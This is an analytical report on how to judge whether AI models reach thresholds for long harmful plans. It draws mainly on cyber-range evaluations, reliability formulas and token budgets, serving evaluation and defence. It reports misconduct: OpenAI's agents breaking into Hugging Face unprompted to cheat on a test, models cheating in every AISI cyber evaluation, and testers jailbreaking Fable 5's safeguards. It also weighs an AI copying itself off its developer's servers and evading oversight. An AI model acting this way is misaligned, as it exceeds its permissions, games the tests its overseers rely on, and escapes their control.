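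In a similar case from biology, published in August 2026, scientists used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, had nearly 300 of them synthesized, and obtained 16 that worked. AI did the design, but the project also needed specially adapted models, expert researchers and extensive laboratory screening. The same design ability could be useful at once to a well-equipped laboratory and almost useless to a novice. We therefore can't infer which harms have become feasible from the label "GPT-7-level" alone, because it leaves out the user's skills and equipment.

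### Routes missing from the list

Working backwards is limited because analysts can only list the routes they think of. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework covers only "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". Karnofsky concedes that his own list is incomplete. For example, it leaves out a model that helps a terrorist choose a better overall strategy without giving any laboratory advice. The problem probably gets worse as models improve, since a system that plans better than people may find routes that people would not.

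The Hugging Face breach shows that this can happen. The attackers were OpenAI's models, looking for information that would help them cheat on a test. An analyst listing ways to attack Hugging Face would probably have begun with a criminal or a hostile state.

An incomplete list of a plan's stages can still show that the plan will fail, because a single essential stage that the actor can't get past is enough to stop it, however good the AI is at everything else. To rule out the harm itself, analysts need a stage that every possible route has to pass through. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, so an analyst can be confident that a lone amateur with an excellent model will not build one, without having imagined every way of trying. Attacks on computer networks rarely have such a stage. An intruder who finds one entrance closed can look for another, and showing that five routes are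 blocked is only weak evidence that a sixth is.

Where routes are hard to foresee, developers can set thresholds for abilities that many routes would need. Karnofsky suggests planning, coordination and evasion of oversight as possible tripwires. Google already has a level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk, including from its own internal use. Such a broad threshold does not identify a particular harm, so defenders learn little from it about which stage to protect.

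## Why a long plan is harder than its steps

A model can be capable of every stage of a plan and still be unlikely to finish it. GPT-5's 50% time horizon on METR's tests is 214 minutes, which means it is expected to succeed about half the time at tasks that take human experts that long. If a plan consisted of ten such tasks in a row, GPT-5 would complete it about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5^10 = 1/1,024), assuming that the tasks are independent and that a single failure ruins the plan. Real plans often break both assumptions.

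### The chaining formula

Suppose a plan has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is p^n. For a plan of 32 steps, that chance is only 3% if each step has a 90% success rate. It rises to 19% at 95% per step, 52% at 98%, and 72% at 99%.

Smooth progress on the steps can therefore look like a sudden threshold for the plan. With 32 steps, the plan's success rate P rises from 10% to 90% while the per-step rate p rises from 93.1% to 99.7%. With 100 steps, the same rise happens between 97.7% and 99.9%. Someone who tested only single steps would see a very good model get slightly better, even though it had gone from usually failing at the whole plan to usually completing it. As models are scaled up, benchmark scores can jump for the same reason. The change is less sudden in terms of errors, because a model that goes from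 93.1% to 99.7% makes about 21 times fewer mistakes.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest plan that a model completes at a chosen success rate s. That length is ln s / ln p steps, where p is the model's accuracy on each step. For a 50% success rate, it is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%, so a tenfold cut in the error rate allows a plan ten times as long.

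They also measured how many simple steps a model could carry out in one go with at least 80% accuracy. Each step meant looking up a number in a list and adding it to a running total. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the formula, those lengths correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step. Although GPT-5 can do a task five times as long, a test of single steps would need tens of thousands of questions to tell the two models apart.

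### Retries and detection

An attacker who fails may be able to start again. If a failed attempt doesn't prevent another and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − P)^k, where P is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If P is 3.4%, ten attempts give a 29% chance of at least one success.

Failed attempts can also alert the defender. Let d be the probability that the defender detects a failure, and suppose that detection ends the campaign. Each attempt then succeeds with probability P, fails unnoticed with probability (1 − P)(1 − d), or fails and gets caught with probability d(1 − P). An unnoticed failure puts the attacker back at the start, so the total chance Q of eventual success satisfies Q = P + (1 − P)(1 − d)Q. Solving for Q gives

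Q = P / (P + d(1 − P)).

The table applies this to a 32-step plan. The last two columns allow any number of attempts until the attacker succeeds or gets caught.

| Success per step | One attempt | Ten free attempts | 10% of failures detected | 50% of failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 29% | 26% | 7% |
| 95% | 19% | 88% | 71% | 32% |
| 98% | 52% | over 99% | 92% | 69% |
| 99% | 72% | over 99% | 96% | 84% |

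Detecting failed attempts helps most against attackers who need many tries. Raising the detection rate from 10% to 50% cuts the weakest attacker's chance of success by about three quarters, but the strongest attacker's only from 96% to 84%. A defender who relies on catching failed attempts therefore loses protection as models improve.

An alarm can also stop an attempt that is going well. If each step has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the campaign, the chance that a plan with 98% success per step succeeds on a single attempt drops from 52% to 38%.

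Retries also use computing power. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of separate expert questions. The gains were smaller on TerminalBench, where a model works through a task on a computer (66% to 72%), and on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro (67% to 70%). Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. An attacker with a fixed budget may therefore do better to let one attempt run for longer.

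### Time horizons as half-lives

The chaining formula needs a count of steps, but many tasks don't divide neatly into steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) instead proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. This is called a constant hazard rate in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail.

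If an agent's hazard rate is constant, its chance of success falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The horizon at any other success rate q is ln q / ln 0.5 times the half-life, which is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. For GPT-5, the horizon would be 69 minutes at 80% and about 3 minutes at 99%.

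Ord compared this curve with METR's results by eye and judged that it fitted about as well overall as the curve METR uses, which has two adjustable parameters instead of one. A constant hazard predicts that the 80% horizon will be 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. However, METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. If the difference were only noise, some models would probably have had ratios above 0.32. The curve fitted human results even less well. Humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

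Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to the same data. Its extra parameter is 1 if the hazard is constant and below 1 if the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the constant-hazard hypothesis. Agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

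This matters because the steps in a plan are usually short. If the parameter is 0.6, GPT-5's 99% horizon is about 11 seconds instead of 3 minutes. METR's own curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". We therefore can't confidently use a model's 50% horizon to work out its reliability on one-minute steps, then multiply those reliabilities to estimate its chance of completing a long plan.

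Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. A constant chance of failure per minute of human time would not produce that pattern.

It isn't clear that the hazard falls within any one task. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure in every hour and the other half a 50% chance. Overall, 30% of agents fail in the first hour, 24% of the remainder in the second and 19% of those left in the third. The overall hazard falls because agents on the hard tasks tend to fail early, so a growing share of the remaining agents are on easy tasks. The hazard within each task stays constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao,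 2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot distinguish this effect from a real decline within tasks.

Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to get around the problem, and found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks and some evidence that it rises for several of the strongest models. This result assumes that the first hour of a long task is as easy as a one-hour task, which may not be true.

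### Comparing the formula with a real test

One published test is long enough to compare with the chaining formula. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that this Anthropic model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 runs. If p^32 is 0.3, then p, the success rate per step, is about 0.963. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, which implies a p of about 0.984. The success rate for the whole attack doubled, although p rose by only about two percentage points.

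The formula also predicts the average number of steps a run should complete. A run completes at least k steps with probability p^k, so the average is p + p^2 + ... + p^32. For p = 0.963 this is about 18, but the earlier version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its three full runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each, whereas the formula predicts 12 for failed runs.

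Since the failed runs got further than expected, the hardest steps may come late in the attack. In an extreme case, the model would always succeed at 31 of the 32 steps but pass the nineteenth only 30% of the time. Three runs in ten would finish, the others would stop after 18 steps, and the average would be 22, as AISI observed. The model could then finish more runs only by getting better at the nineteenth step, and it would finish every run if it always passed that step.

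Ten runs are too few to establish that the late steps are harder. If p were 0.976 at every step, the model would also average 22 steps and would finish 46% of the time. It would then finish three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 provides a little more evidence for hard late steps. It averaged 16 steps, which corresponds to a 22% chance of finishing under the formula. It finished none of its ten runs, which would happen about 9% of the time if the formula held.

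The steps may not form a strict chain either, and a model that can skip or reorder steps will get further than the formula predicts. Some runs may also have ended because they reached the 100-million-token limit, since AISI found that performance was still improving up to that point.

AISI's network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the test measures P but not d. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that relevant tests probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests are more expensive, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

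### When steps are not independent

The formula assumes that any mistake ends the plan, but an agent that notices a mistake can often try the step again. Retrying a step helps much more than restarting the plan. If each step works 90% of the time, a second independent try raises that to 99%, and the chance of completing 32 steps rises from 3% to 72%. With ten attempts at the whole plan instead, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 29%.

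Models have become better at recovering from mistakes. METR's researchers compared failed runs of an early GPT-4 version and a later model, and found that the later one was much more likely to adapt and less likely to repeat a failed action. Recovery is still a weak point, though. Irregular built *CyScenarioBench*, a cybersecurity benchmark, in response to models that did well on individual tasks but often failed to put them in sequence or to fix errors they had caused.

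*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) studied six models in simulated networks and also found that they recovered poorly from failures. Switching tools or rewording a command did not count as recovery if the model kept the assumption that had failed. Each model also checked its own work, and an AI judge rated its explanations as less cautious when it declared success than when it declared failure. An agent that wrongly believes a step has worked has no reason to try it again, and may base the rest of the plan on the mistake.

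Difficulty was uneven in these networks too, with problems clustered at the stages where an agent had to obtain login credentials or move between machines. In one of the two scenarios, no model reached the last three of the ten stages that a human expert had laid out, even in its best run.

Alternative routes help in the same way as second tries. A five-stage plan with a 70% chance of success at each stage works 17% of the time. With two independent routes through every stage, each stage succeeds 91% of the time and the plan 62%. But the routes have to fail for different reasons. If two ways into a network depend on the same stolen password, both fail if that password has been changed.

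For a given success rate per step, shared causes of failure make a single attempt at the whole plan more likely to succeed but make retries less useful. Suppose a model fails at every step in the 10% of cases where it misunderstands its target, and succeeds at every step otherwise. Its success rate is 90% both per step and for the whole plan, far above the 3% that the formula gives. But if the cause of failure persists between attempts, retrying doesn't help. A 3.4% success rate could mean that the model always succeeds against 3.4% of targets and never against the rest, in which case ten attempts at the same target are no better than one.

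Real tasks are somewhere in between. When one model repeated the same task in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, a figure Zhao takes from Nguyen and Fithian. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. The table's retry figures are therefore probably too high for an attacker who keeps using the same model on the same target.

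Finally, a plan's length can make its steps harder. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic in which the 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. The model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs on the short version and 72% on the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens.

Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes can also cause more mistakes. When they inserted errors into a model's record of its earlier answers, its later answers became less accurate. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not. A model with this weakness is even less likely to complete a long plan than the chaining formula implies.

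### Which plans tolerate failure

A plan can succeed despite failed attempts if the actor can retry with little effort or expense and without alerting anyone. For example, an attacker can search for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer, where they can check whether a flaw is real and the defender never sees the failed attempts. Failures also matter less when there are many separate targets. A criminal group that attacks 1,000 small companies with a 3.4% chance of success at each would break into 34 on average, and it makes little difference to the group which ones. In such cases, a model can be past the capability threshold even though nearly all its attempts fail.

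Other plans allow only one attempt. If a thief sets off the alarm at a closely watched company, the company may block the way in, and a group that ruins its only supply of a rare material can't start again. An AI that tried to copy itself off its developer's servers might get only one chance, since a developer who noticed would probably restrict or retrain it. If every failure leads to detection, d is 1 and the total chance is P. A 90% chance of completing 32 steps then requires 99.7% reliability at each step, and 1,000 steps would require 99.99%.

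Many plans mix steps that can be rehearsed with steps that must succeed the first time. Suppose 24 of a plan's 32 steps are preparation that the attacker can check and repeat in private until they work. If each of the other eight has a 95% chance of success, the plan works 66% of the time, compared with 19% if all 32 had to succeed the first time. Rehearsal therefore lowers the capability threshold, and defenders gain most by making the steps that can't be rehearsed harder or more numerous.

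A plan that each group can attempt only once can still be dangerous if many groups try it. If 100 groups each have an independent 3.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. Groups that use the same model would tend to fail for the same reasons, and defenders would learn from the early attempts, so the true figure would be lower. But if a single success would be catastrophic, evaluators have to consider how many groups would try as well as how likely each is to succeed.

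## What tests of long cyberattacks show

Cyberattacks are the best-measured kind of multi-step harmful plan, because testers can run a complete attack without harming anyone. They can build a network of virtual machines that behaves much like a real company's, use software to check whether the attacker reached the data, and reset everything for the next run. They can also compare an AI's performance with that of penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems. Other harmful plans have no such replica. In biology, testers have to substitute a safe laboratory task for the real one, and nobody can repeatedly stage a realistic seizure of power to measure how often it succeeds.

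Long attacks are also cheap to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated corporate network at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

### Single skills and whole attacks

Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges set by AISI. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

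A cyber range tests whether a model can combine such skills into an attack. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* lists three ways a range differs from a capture-the-flag challenge. The range closely resembles the systems that evaluators are worried about, measures effects other than finding a flag, and has a network complicated enough that the agent has to plan a route through it.

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. An agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones according to McFadyen and colleagues. The agent has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar programs operate. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system,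 a computer system that runs physical equipment.

GPT-5.5 was more reliable on single-skill tasks than on a long attack. AISI has six such tasks that should each take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth every time without that limit. But it completed the 32-step attack in only 3 of 10 runs. This is partly because the attack is longer than any of those tasks, but the attack also requires the model to keep track of many machines and use what it finds on one to get into the next.

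### Seven models in eighteen months

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each generation did better than the one before it with the same number of tokens.

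Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million also improved results, by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. The person running the attack could get this improvement by spending more money, without any special skill.

The industrial range was much harder. The most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and the best run reached three.

In the best run on the corporate network, a model completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps represent only about six of the estimated 14 hours an expert would need for the whole attack. If they were the first 22 steps, they would take an expert an average of about 16 minutes each, and the last ten would average about 48 minutes. This fits the pattern of Mythos Preview's failed runs, which also suggests that the hardest steps come late.

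AISI estimates in this study that the whole attack would take a human expert 14 hours, but its posts since April 2026 give 20 hours, with no explanation for the change. Neither estimate comes from timing a person who completed the range. Twenty hours is AISI's current estimate and the one to use for comparisons with other tasks, although the real uncertainty is probably at least as wide as the gap between the two. The counts of completed steps and runs don't depend on either estimate.

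### The first complete attacks

No model finished either range until April 2026, when AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed the corporate attack. The table gives the main results since then, with Opus 4.6 for comparison. Most of these runs had a budget of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Results published | Corporate network completed | Industrial system completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | No |
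| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 6 of 10 | No |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 8 of 10 | Not reported |

The Opus 5 result comes from a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, as quoted by the blogger onyxdigital in *It was in the system card*. It is the highest score in the table, but ten runs are too few to show that Opus 5 is the best attacker. A score of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate between 26% and 88%, and a score of 8 with a rate between 44% and 97%.

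Other evidence suggests that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi notes that the model did worse on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage operations, and that Anthropic chose not to train it on cyber tasks. AISI judged Opus 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking small networks with weak security. thezvi doubts that Opus 5 is as capable as the other two, but can see why AISI's tests led to that judgement. The range had probably become too easy to separate the strongest models. Opus 5's score also suggests that a developer can't keep a model below this level just by leaving cyber tasks out of its training, since general skill at long computer tasks may be enough to reach it.

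Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos Preview made a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Critics had argued that Anthropic exaggerated the model's abilities, partly because GPT-5.5 matched it on various cyber benchmarks. Results on the ranges partly support both sides. GPT-5.5 equalled the first version of Mythos Preview on the corporate network, but only the newer version of Mythos Preview has completed the industrial attack.

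Claude Fable 5 is the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released to the public, with added safeguards. When the safeguards flag a cyber request, the weaker Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. Anthropic therefore considers Fable 5 about as capable as Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks and reports no separate cyber results for it. A long attack gives such safeguards many chances to intervene. On a test of exploit writing, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

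Within a few hours, AISI's testers got past Fable 5's safeguards on single questions about attacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task by the time it was released. They were still trying at that point, so the result doesn't show how long the safeguards would hold up against a longer effort.

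Anthropic released its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes their cyber abilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. But the card's capability tests cover finding and exploiting individual flaws, so they give little information about how either model would do on a 32-step attack.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 59% of attempts on average in CyScenarioBench's multi-stage scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so an attacker who could retry after a few failures would have done much better than the 59% average. These percentages can't be compared directly with those from AISI's ranges, because the scenarios differ in length and difficulty.

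### Open-weight models

The restrictions on Mythos 5 and the safeguards on Fable 5 only help while other models can't do the same. AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on the corporate network. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, averaged 11 steps, about as far as Opus 4.5 had reached less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cyber models even when new.

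Across its cyber tests, AISI put these models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It treats ranges as weaker evidence than its larger set of single-skill tasks. A range score also doesn't show whether a stalled model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of the plan.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, got further. AISI assessed it jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten runs. This result fits AISI's estimate of the gap, because Kimi K3's average was close to that of Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

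Kimi K3 also failed to run arbitrary code on the target in any of the 41 tasks in a test of writing exploits for a browser component. The best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average. A model can therefore complete the corporate range without being able to write the most serious kind of exploit. AISI builds its ranges around outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and there is always a path to the goal. Completing the range is therefore good evidence that a model can put a long attack together, but weak evidence that it could find its own way into a hardened target.

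Price matters as well as ability. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the $85 that one Opus run cost, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help most if the attacker had many separate targets.

### How the budget moves the threshold

The token limit in a test can determine whether a model reaches a capability threshold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. If evaluators had set a threshold at completing the attack even once, a test capped at 10 million tokens would have put every model below it, including the version of Mythos Preview that finishes 6 times out of 10 with a higher limit. At Opus 4.6 prices, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens adds about $77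 to the cost of a run.

Extra tokens can partly make up for a weaker model. Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens to about 16 with 100 million. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in its first test with 100 million. If Opus 4.6 gained another six steps from the next tenfold increase, it would match that average with a billion tokens, at a cost of about $850. Nobody has shown that the trend continues that far, and harder late steps might well slow it down, but the cost is low enough that evaluators can't ignore the possibility.

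The security firm XBOW found a similar trade-off when it compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 on finding vulnerabilities. Giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

Longer tasks need larger token budgets. In AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent used to solve a task rose roughly in line with the time a skilled human would need. The fitted power law has an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a human twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. An hour of human work takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are most like a complete harmful plan.

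Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones did. One recent model had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks about 40 minutes long when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks about four hours long when given 50 million. Evaluators who keep the same token limit every year to make results comparable will underestimate each new model's abilities by more than they did the previous model's.

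AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* shows why the token budget matters for thresholds. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could be enough to change a risk assessment. Irregular, which worked with AISI on this research, suggests measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls at first as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

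By a rough estimate, each completed corporate attack would cost about $700. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, which would put a 100-million-token run at about $425, and 6 of 10 runs succeeded. A skilled penetration tester would probably charge more for 20 hours of work. A criminal group could easily afford $700, so a threshold for misuse by criminals should assume a budget at least this large.

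Extra tokens don't help with every task. On a healthcare benchmark, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an exploit. It may help less with staying hidden, because an intruder often can't tell whether anyone has noticed. On a monitored network, a longer run also gives defenders more activity to notice.

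### Defences and the way in

AISI's two ranges are easier than most real networks. They are small, with no defenders, no penalty for setting off alerts, and little of the usual security software. An agent also starts with access to the network and a stated goal, so it doesn't have to break in or choose a target. AISI concludes only that the best models can attack small, weakly defended company networks that they already have access to.

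A third range, "Doing Life", adds basic protection. Every machine runs antivirus software, outdated protocols are switched off, and network traffic must carry cryptographic signatures so that nobody can alter it on the way. None of the models AISI had tested by June 2026 had completed the range, although the best runs reached step 21 of 23. The protection stopped the models from finishing but did not keep them out of most of the network. This range has no active defenders either, so nobody acts on the detections the system records.

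AISI said in May 2026 that it was adding active defences to its ranges. As of late October, its list of blog posts included no results from a range with those defences. AISI did report in a July blog post that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Real intruders take shortcuts too, but a shortcut that depends on a quirk of the test would not exist in a company's network. Some apparent successes may therefore overstate a model's skill.

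*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests some of what AISI's ranges leave out. In the first of its two parts, agents look for 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, the kind of system an intruder might get in through. In the second, they start from an entry point and try to spread through eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Some of these networks have security software and honeypots, which are decoy machines that reveal an intruder who touches them. The design also allows for an operator who watches the network and reacts to suspicious behaviour, which is closer to an active defence than anything in AISI's published ranges.

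The best of the six systems, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more specific hints, such as which known flaws were present, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. The systems' results were unstable from run to run, and they often failed to complete multi-step attacks inside the networks. Some found ways past the security software, but they also triggered honeypots and left warning signs for defenders. Liu and colleagues conclude that these systems cannot yet reliably carry out attacks from start to finish.

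A score of 16.1% on the web tasks means finding about 18 of 110 flaws, or more than one per application on average. An intruder may need only one, so the low score is less reassuring than it seems. However, the finds could be concentrated in a few applications, and not every flaw gives an attacker a foothold. The instability is stronger evidence of a weakness, because a plan that depends on dozens of steps is much less likely to succeed if the model can't repeat its best performance.

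Models may be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at the rest of an attack. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. This is limited evidence, since the whole set has only 22 challenges. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a compatible view in March 2026, finding that attacks by the models of that time were noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

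If the models' main weakness is getting detected, a defended network should lower their success rates by more than its extra steps would suggest, because one alarm can end an attack. Most of the progress measured on undefended ranges would then matter less against defended networks. Nobody has yet published a measurement of this effect for the strongest models.

AI-driven attacks have also succeeded against live networks outside the laboratory. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organizations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded. People made decisions at a few points and had to check the model's findings because it sometimes invented results. The models available by mid-2026 were far better at long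 attacks, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to.

AISI has also tested frontier models on its own research platform, which is a real system. One model found a five-step path that would let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The path is far shorter than 32 steps, but nobody had planted it for the model to find.

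### A new version under the same name

Mythos Preview's success rate on the corporate network rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 without a new model release. AISI had received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved at a particular point in its training. The earlier checkpoint had failed on the industrial range because it got stuck in the office part of the network before reaching the industrial equipment. The newer one completed that range in 3 of 10 runs.

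The rise on the corporate network could be partly luck. Two identical models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time if each had ten runs. The industrial result makes luck less likely, because no model had completed that range before. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates of what the best models can do.

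A model with a new name won't necessarily do better on every task, either. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the strongest cyber model it had evaluated up to June 2026, but the early checkpoints that AISI tested did not complete the industrial attack. They completed two of the seven milestones involving industrial equipment. AISI draws no strong conclusion from this about how well Mythos 5 could attack real industrial systems.

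A threshold should therefore apply to a particular checkpoint with a particular budget. If a company updates a model after approving it, the original tests may not cover the version it offers customers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's partners also received the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It had the same name as the version AISI first tested, but it could complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier version could not.

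## How evaluators decide whether a model has reached a threshold

If a model finishes six of ten simulated attacks, evaluators still have to judge whether it could cause the harm that the threshold describes. They use three verdicts: the model is below the threshold with a margin, they cannot rule out that it has reached the threshold, or it is above the threshold.

### The three verdicts

Evaluators compare the threshold with the range of abilities that the evidence allows. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% range from 75 to 350 minutes. If a harm required a horizon of one hour, the model would be above the threshold, because the whole range is above one hour. If the harm required 20 hours, the model would be well below the threshold. If it required four hours, evaluators could not rule out that the model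 had reached the threshold, although their best estimate would be well under four hours.

It is usually easier to show that a model is above a threshold than below it. A single verified success proves that the model can do a task at least sometimes, but a failure may only mean that the testers wrote a poor prompt, stopped too early or set an impossible task. To conclude that a model is below a threshold, evaluators therefore need both a low score and evidence that the model used its full ability on the test and that better prompts or more computing power wouldn't change the result. They also need a safety margin for whatever they missed and for the improvements the developer will make next.

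The second verdict triggers precautions because waiting for proof can cost far more than acting early. Let q be the probability that the model is past the threshold, C the cost of safeguards, and L the expected loss they would prevent if it is. Safeguards are worthwhile when qL > C, or q > C/L. If they cost $100 million and would prevent an expected loss of $10 billion, any probability above 1% justifies them. Requiring proof before developers had to act would also give them an incentive to run weak tests to avoid safeguards.

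### Below the threshold: GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

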